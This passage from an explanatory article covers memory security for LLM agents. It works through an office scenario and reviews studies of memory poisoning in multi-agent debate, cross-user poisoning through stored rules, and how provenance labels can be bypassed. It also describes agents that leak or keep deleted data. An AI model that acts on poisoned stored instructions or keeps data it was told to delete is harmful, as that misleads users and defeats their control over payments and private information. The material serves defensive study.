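The other agents usually rejected the claim when a teammate made it, but often accepted it when it appeared as part of the team's past experience. In one medical case, which asked which drug to avoid in heart disease, an honest agent recognised the problem with the drug that was the correct answer but still chose another because of the stored guidance.

A more selective memory system, G-Memory, reduced the success rates in the last column to between 22% and 40%. With G-Memory and no attacker, the stored claim was less effective than the direct one on common misconceptions (13.9% against 25.3%), so memory doesn't always make a false claim more persuasive. An auditing model that reviewed the debates afterwards reduced the rates in the last column by 12 to 34 points, but the attack still succeeded on 67.2% of the medical questions.

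The conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the later question in advance. The simpler memory also saved a debate only if the team's answer matched an answer key, which an office doesn't have. But the reason the attack works could apply to Maya's team. Suppose she approves a payment to Orla that turns out fine, and the assistant saves the whole exchange as an example of how to pay suppliers, including Tom's remark that Orla's latest email always has the right account. Maya approved only that payment and may never have considered the remark.

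The two attacks need different checks. In cross-user poisoning, the agent follows a rule from someone who has no authority over the task. In Ahn and Chang's attack, the agents believe a false statement because one of them made it during a task the team completed successfully. Ahn and Chang recommend validating each contribution before saving it, instead of trusting everything in the record of a successful task.

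### Private and shared stores

A survey, *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), finds that systems with several agents either share all their memory, which leaks private information, or keep each agent's memory separate, which prevents them from learning from one another. Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, propose something in between:

1. After each piece of work, a model turns the conversation into short notes. The system attaches a permanent record to each note of the user, the agents and the resources involved, and the time.
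2. A write policy decides what goes into the user's private store and what goes into a shared one. In the experiments, a model redacts or rewrites notes before the system saves them.
3. When somebody makes a request, software looks up which agents that person may use now, and which resources each agent may open now.
4. The agent receives only notes that pass both checks.

For a note $m$, a user $u$ and an agent $a$ at time $t$, the checks are

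$$\text{agents}(m) \subseteq \text{agents}(u,t) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{resources}(m) \subseteq \text{resources}(a,t).$$

The software checks permissions each time somebody asks, instead of relying on those that applied when the agent wrote the note. If the company stops Tom's agent from opening the salary plan, that agent can no longer see any note that lists the plan as a source, and nobody has to search for those notes.

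In one test, five simulated users asked overlapping questions about news articles. Sharing memory reduced calls to outside resources by up to 61% compared with separate memories, and accuracy was slightly better. In another test, researchers granted and withdrew permissions over eight periods, and agents used only the resources open to them at the time. None of the experiments included an attacker.

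The resource checks don't protect information that didn't come from a resource. If Maya mentions the raises in conversation, the note's resource set is empty, so every user passes the check. If she and Tom use the same agent, only the write policy, which a model carries out, keeps that note from him. The checks also control only who may read a note. Maya is allowed to read Tom's rule about bank details, so the assistant would retrieve it when handling her payment. The record would include his name, but nothing in the design would stop the assistant from following the rule.

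Simpler methods can prevent some leaks. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which one user's notes reached another because the system searched everyone's notes together. The system could prevent this by storing each user's notes separately, filtering searches by owner, or checking who owns each result. *AIM* (2026) puts the restriction in the search index, so a note the system has classified as private can't come up in anyone else's search.

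*Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) describes a system that also limits who can change a saved rule. It stores task settings and finished work instead of conversations. A workspace's owners and stewards can change its task settings, while viewers can only ask questions and add their own data. If Tom were a viewer of the payments workspace, he couldn't save his rule there.

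### Keeping labels from one request to the next

*SPA*, the system whose planner writes a complete plan before any tool runs, keeps labels on the results it saves. Suppose Maya asks it on Monday to fetch Orla's invoice and on Tuesday to pay it:

1. On Monday, the planner writes a plan to fetch the invoice, and software checks the plan's labels before running it.
2. The software saves the invoice with an untrusted label. It saves a description separately, which states what the item is and why the agent fetched it.
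3. On Tuesday, the planner sees the description but not the invoice. It writes a plan that retrieves the saved item and pays the account listed in it.
4. The software restores the invoice's label before it checks this plan. The account number is still untrusted, so the check rejects the payment.

If a quarantined model summarises the invoice in between, the summary inherits the untrusted label.

To test this, the researchers split AgentDojo's 97 tasks into series of two to five requests. When nobody attacked the agent, it completed 35.3% of the tasks with label checks and 62.5% without them. The gap arose mainly because the checks rejected plans that used outside data in actions requiring trusted data. Hiding the saved contents from the planner reduced performance much less. When an earlier request had saved the necessary item, a later plan retrieved it 89.9% of the time with label checks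 and 95.4% without them.

The experiment measures the drawbacks of label checks much better than their security benefit, because *SPA* acknowledges that its attack is a weak test of delayed poisoning. Attacks succeeded in 0.3% of runs without the checks and 0.2% with them. Even when the planner could read the saved contents, the rate was only 0.6%.

The design also assumes that the user's request is trusted, so Tom's rule falls outside the attacks it covers. The planner receives records of earlier requests, so its input could include the rule when it plans Maya's payment. If the plan took the account number from Orla's latest email, the label check would still block the payment. But if Tom had put an account number in the rule, the planner could copy that number into the plan. *SPA* gives any value the planner writes into a plan the same label as the current request. The number would then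 have the label of Maya's request, and the payment would go through.

A shared version would have to label each request with its author, and each plan with everyone who wrote a request the planner read. The design allows this because its labels don't have to form a single scale from least to most trusted. Maya's plan would then have the writer set {Maya, Tom}, which would stop the payment. Alternatively, the system could keep Tom's old requests away from the planner when it works for Maya.

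### What a stored item should record

The assistant's software needs certain facts about each saved item, in fields that the model can't rewrite. For Tom's rule and the summary of the salary plan, they might be:

| Field | Tom's rule about bank details | Summary of the salary plan |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Tom | Maya |
| Readers | Maya and Tom | Maya, and Tom while he may open the plan |
| Endorsed uses | None | Planning the team's budget |
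| Expiry | 30 April, when Orla's change of bank should be complete | End of the pay round |
| Made from | Tom's message of 3 March | The salary plan, as it stood on 10 March |

With these fields, the assistant can check Tom's rule with Maya instead of ignoring it. It can tell her that in March Tom asked for payments to follow Orla's latest email, and ask whether she wants that. If she agrees, the software can record her endorsement for this payment.

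When the assistant makes a new note from several old ones, the software should join their writer and reader sets as it does within a conversation, and give the new note the earliest of their expiry dates. Without the date rule, the assistant could extend Tom's rule indefinitely by copying it into a new summary every month with a fresh expiry date. Endorsements shouldn't carry over, since each covers only its stated use.

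The software should check the sources' current permissions to decide who can read the summary. If it saved a fixed list of readers that included Tom, he could still read the summary after Maya removed his access to the plan.

An expiry date should depend on how much harm an outdated item could do. Tom's preference for short replies could last for years, but a supplier's bank details might need rechecking after a few weeks. An expired item can stay in an archive for investigations, as long as the assistant no longer acts on it.

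### Revocation and deletion

Suppose the company discovers that the email with the new account number was fraudulent and deletes it. By then, the assistant may have copied the number into a supplier record, used that record to make a payment template, and mentioned the new account in a monthly summary. Deleting the email leaves all of these in place. The system has to record which sources it used to make each item, so that it can find everything that came directly or indirectly from the email.

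The system can then delete those items or rebuild them without the email. Deletion is simpler but would destroy the rest of the monthly summary along with the account number. Rebuilding requires the other sources and more calls to the model. A summary that the model wrote from fifty emails counts as derived from all fifty, so withdrawing a few old emails could force the system to rebuild much of its memory.

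Information may still be good after a person loses access to it. If Tom may no longer read the salary plan, the system should hide its summary of the plan from him but keep it for Maya. The checks that Rezazadeh and colleagues designed can do this, provided that notes made from other notes still list the original sources. If the system lists only the files the assistant opened, and the assistant answers from the saved summary without opening the plan, the new note will list no sources and the check will miss it.

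*GateMem* (2026) measures how well agents keep to access limits and deletion requests. It has 91 long, invented histories set in hospitals, offices, schools and households, with about 13 people in each. These are the results for the office histories with GPT-5.4, in percent:

| What the agent can consult | Legitimate questions answered | Failures to protect information | Failures to forget |
|---|---|---|---|
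| The whole history | 89.6 | 33.9 | 4.5 |
| Messages found by a search | 74.0 | 29.8 | 9.5 |
| Messages found by a search that uses access rules | 76.0 | 19.9 | 6.3 |
| Notes in Mem0, a memory system | 40.3 | 16.4 | 14.4 |

None of these methods does well on all three measures. Adding access rules to the search reduced failures to protect information by about ten points. It did not reduce useful answers in this setting, but it reduced them considerably in the others. The last column probably overstates how often deleted information came back, because refusing to answer also counts as a failure when the agent should report that it has no such memory.

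The test measures only what the agent tells people. An agent that kept every item it was supposed to delete but never mentioned any of them would get a perfect score for forgetting. The agent could still reveal the information later if somebody asked in a new way or the company changed the model. *GateMem* found that GPT-4o mini, a weaker model, often confirmed a deleted detail when asked a simple yes-or-no question about it. A company that has promised to delete something must therefore also check its stored summaries, search indexes and backups.

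Revocation can't make Tom forget salaries he has already read, or bring back money the assistant has sent. But if the system recorded which items the assistant used for each payment, the company can list every payment that went to the false account and ask the bank to try to recover the money.
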